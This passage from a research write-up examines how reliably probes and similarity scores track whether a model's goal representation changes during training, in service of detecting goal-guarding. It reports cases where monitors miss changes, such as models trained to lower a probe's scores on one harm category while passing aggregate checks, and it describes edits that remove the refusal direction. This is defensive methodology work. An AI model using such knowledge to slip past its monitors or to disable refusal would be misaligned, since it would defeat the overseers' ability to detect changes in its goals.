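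1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the total number of prompts per class, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts per class, this cosine ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found similar values, 0.966 to 0.975, in seven other models. A cosine of 0.98 between two checkpoints could therefore fall short of 1 mostly because of estimation noise.

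Varshney then quantized the model and measured this noise again in each quantized version, because quantization might have made the estimates noisier. At 4-bit precision, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Pairs of estimates within the 4-bit model had an average cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. At 8-bit precision, the cosine with the original was 0.9999. Varshney reports this as "no detected movement" because the study included no equivalence test. The rule for detecting movement was deliberately cautious and would have missed any rotation under about 14°.

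Resampling prompts can understate the uncertainty if they all share the same framing text. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) estimated directions that separate evaluation from deployment. Two estimates had a cosine of 0.9995 when they used the same framing text with different tasks, but 0.37 when the framing text differed. A researcher tracking a goal would need to repeat the comparison with several framing texts.

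Neighbouring checkpoints show how much a score changes during ordinary training. In Shire and Kim's study, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 5.9 when supervised fine-tuning turned the OLMo-2 base model into a chat model, though the prompt format changed too. It rose by only 5% and 6% in the next two stages. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart would give a finer baseline. But small changes can add up. If AUROC fell by 0.005 ten times, each fall would be within a margin of 0.02, but the total fall would be 0.05. A claim that a goal stayed the same throughout training therefore needs a direct comparison between the first and last checkpoints.

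Researchers should also probe for an unrelated concept, such as the subject of a text, over the same interval. If that probe and the goal probe both stay accurate, training may have barely changed the model, and the result provides little evidence about goal-guarding. A more interesting result would be a goal probe that stayed accurate while comparable probes got worse. The concepts should have similar variance and initial AUROC, since both affect how easily AUROC falls.

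### Planting a known change

Baselines show how much a score varies when nothing important has changed. Researchers use a positive control to test whether the score also responds to important changes. They make a known change at several sizes and find the smallest one that each tracker reliably detects.

The easiest way to check whether a measure would detect a change is to edit recorded activations or scores. Varshney did this with simulated data. Shifting all the scores left AUROC unchanged, as expected, but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13.

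The earlier formulas give rough estimates of how large a rotation or replacement must be before it is detectable. In the invented study with 500 inputs, a detectable fall of 0.022 in AUROC corresponds to a rotation of about 28°. If a layer has 20 effective dimensions and only CKA falls of more than 0.01 stand out from ordinary variation, training could replace a goal feature that accounts for up to about 2.2% of the variance without a detectable fall in CKA. Planting rotations and replacements in real activations would test these estimates.

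Editing activations doesn't show what a change produced by training would look like, so a stronger control trains the change into the model. Shire and Kim trained 30 models, each to lower the probe's scores on one of three categories of harmful prompt while leaving its scores on other prompts unchanged. The intended shift was one or two standard deviations, with five models for each category and size. For one category, three of the five models with the larger shift passed checks on overall AUROC and on benign prompts' scores, even though the share of that category's prompts that the probe caught fell by at least 10 percentage points. A test on labelled prompts from each category detected the change in all three, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the results. A goal could likewise change for one kind of plan while an average over all plans hardly moved.

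As a control for goal tracking, researchers could train a model to choose paperclip plans, then train copies of it towards staples by increasing amounts. Each copy's choices between the two products would show how far its goal had moved, provided it had no reason to hide its preference. Other copies should get the same amounts of unrelated training, to measure false alarms. The people reading the trackers shouldn't know which training each copy received.

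### What later training does to a planted direction

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied what happens to a planted change when training continues. They presented an earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They edited the weights of five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to remove or weaken the direction associated with refusal. Separately, they strengthened a direction associated with short answers. They then trained each edited model further with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a separate model scores highly.

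Removing refusal cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. After supervised fine-tuning the rate was 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. After RLHF it was 7%. Five repeats of one RLHF run gave rates between 13% and 16%, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the large recovery after supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used different data, and RLHF had a learning rate ten times smaller and fewer than half as many updates, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning reverses planted changes less than supervised fine-tuning does.

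Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs, including those in which refusal came back. The updates affected the edited direction about 2.9 times as much as an average random direction, but almost none of this restored the original weights. Glass and colleagues infer that the models recovered refusal in some other way, which they didn't trace.

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the planted change's effect on refusal, but anyone who checked only the edited weights would have concluded that the change hadn't moved. Researchers who use a planted direction as a control therefore have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training. Glass and colleagues didn't test frozen probes, CKA or SVCCA, so we don't know how well those methods would have done. They also altered tendencies that the models already had, and a newly planted goal might behave differently.

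### Narrow training leaves unusually visible marks

A tracker may look more sensitive on a specially trained test model than it would be on an ordinary one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found activation shifts related to the training subject even on unrelated text, and tested whether an AI agent could use them to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The agent saw words associated with the shift and text that the model wrote when the shift was amplified, and could send five prompts to the versions of the model from before and after training. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without those words and text did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

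Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and the traces of narrow training were strong enough to dominate the effects of chat training. When the experimenters compared the narrowly trained chat model with the original base model, the agent did about as well as before, even though this comparison also included everything that chat training had changed.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the marks. The experimenters kept 40,000 narrow training documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary ones. Even the smallest addition weakened the marks substantially, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. But mixing could also weaken what the model learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the marks almost entirely, and the model also learned the planted false facts less well.

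If experimenters give a model a goal involving staples by training it only on documents about staples, a tracker might detect the constant shift towards that subject and miss the goal. CKA and SVCCA ignore such a shift at a single layer, so the problem is probably worse for a frozen probe's operating point or a measure of average movement. Mixing in ordinary text would make the control more realistic, if the experimenters confirmed that the model still acquired the goal. They could also train a second model on the same subject without the goal, much as Nghiem and colleagues paired dangerous advice about extreme sports with sensible advice. If the tracker responds equally to both models, it has detected the subject rather than the goal.

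### Searching over layers, probes and scores

A study that tests many layers but reports only one can show a change that didn't happen or make a real one look small. Suppose that AUROC hasn't changed at any of 17 layers, and that each layer's measurement has an independent standard error of 0.008. The largest measured fall would be about 0.014 on average, and there would be a 58% chance that at least one layer showed a significant change at the 5% level. If AUROC had really fallen by 0.02 at every layer, the smallest measured fall would be only about 0.006 on average. Measurements at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces these effects but doesn't remove them.

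Real differences between layers add to the problem. When Shire and Kim compared versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral base model, the false-positive rate barely changed at their chosen layer (a ratio of 1.01) but nearly tripled at the worst one. They chose the layer using only the older model, so they couldn't have picked it for its stability, but the result still applies only to that layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* covered 17 concepts in 29 models and found that many directions rotated a lot across the layers where the model was assembling the concept. At a fixed layer in that region, the direction might appear to drift if training only shifted this assembly to slightly earlier or later layers.

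The choice of threshold and token position can also change the verdict. Shire and Kim's false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 main cases when the original threshold flagged 1% of benign prompts, but in only six of those when it flagged 5%. Reading the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, and reselecting the layer to suit, changed the verdict on three updates. Researchers who use similarity scores also have to choose which one, and because no score was consistently best in Ding and colleagues' tests, they can easily justify a favourite after seeing the results.

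Writing down the choices in advance limits this freedom. Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions in their own repository, most of them before they had the results. Of the 24 they marked as failed, at least 16 had predicted too large an effect, so their expectations could easily have biased a choice of layer made after seeing the results. A researcher who can't choose in advance can pick the layer, probe and score on one set of inputs and test them on another, though this doesn't help if the real change is at a layer they didn't pick.

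When researchers test several layers, the correction they need depends on their claim. If they claim that the representation moved at one or more of 17 layers, each test needs a stricter standard, such as a p-value below 0.05/17, or about 0.003. They can leave each test at the 5% level when claiming that the representation stayed within the margin at all 17, but every layer has to pass. A single noisy layer can therefore block the claim, and more data from that layer would show whether its representation had really changed.
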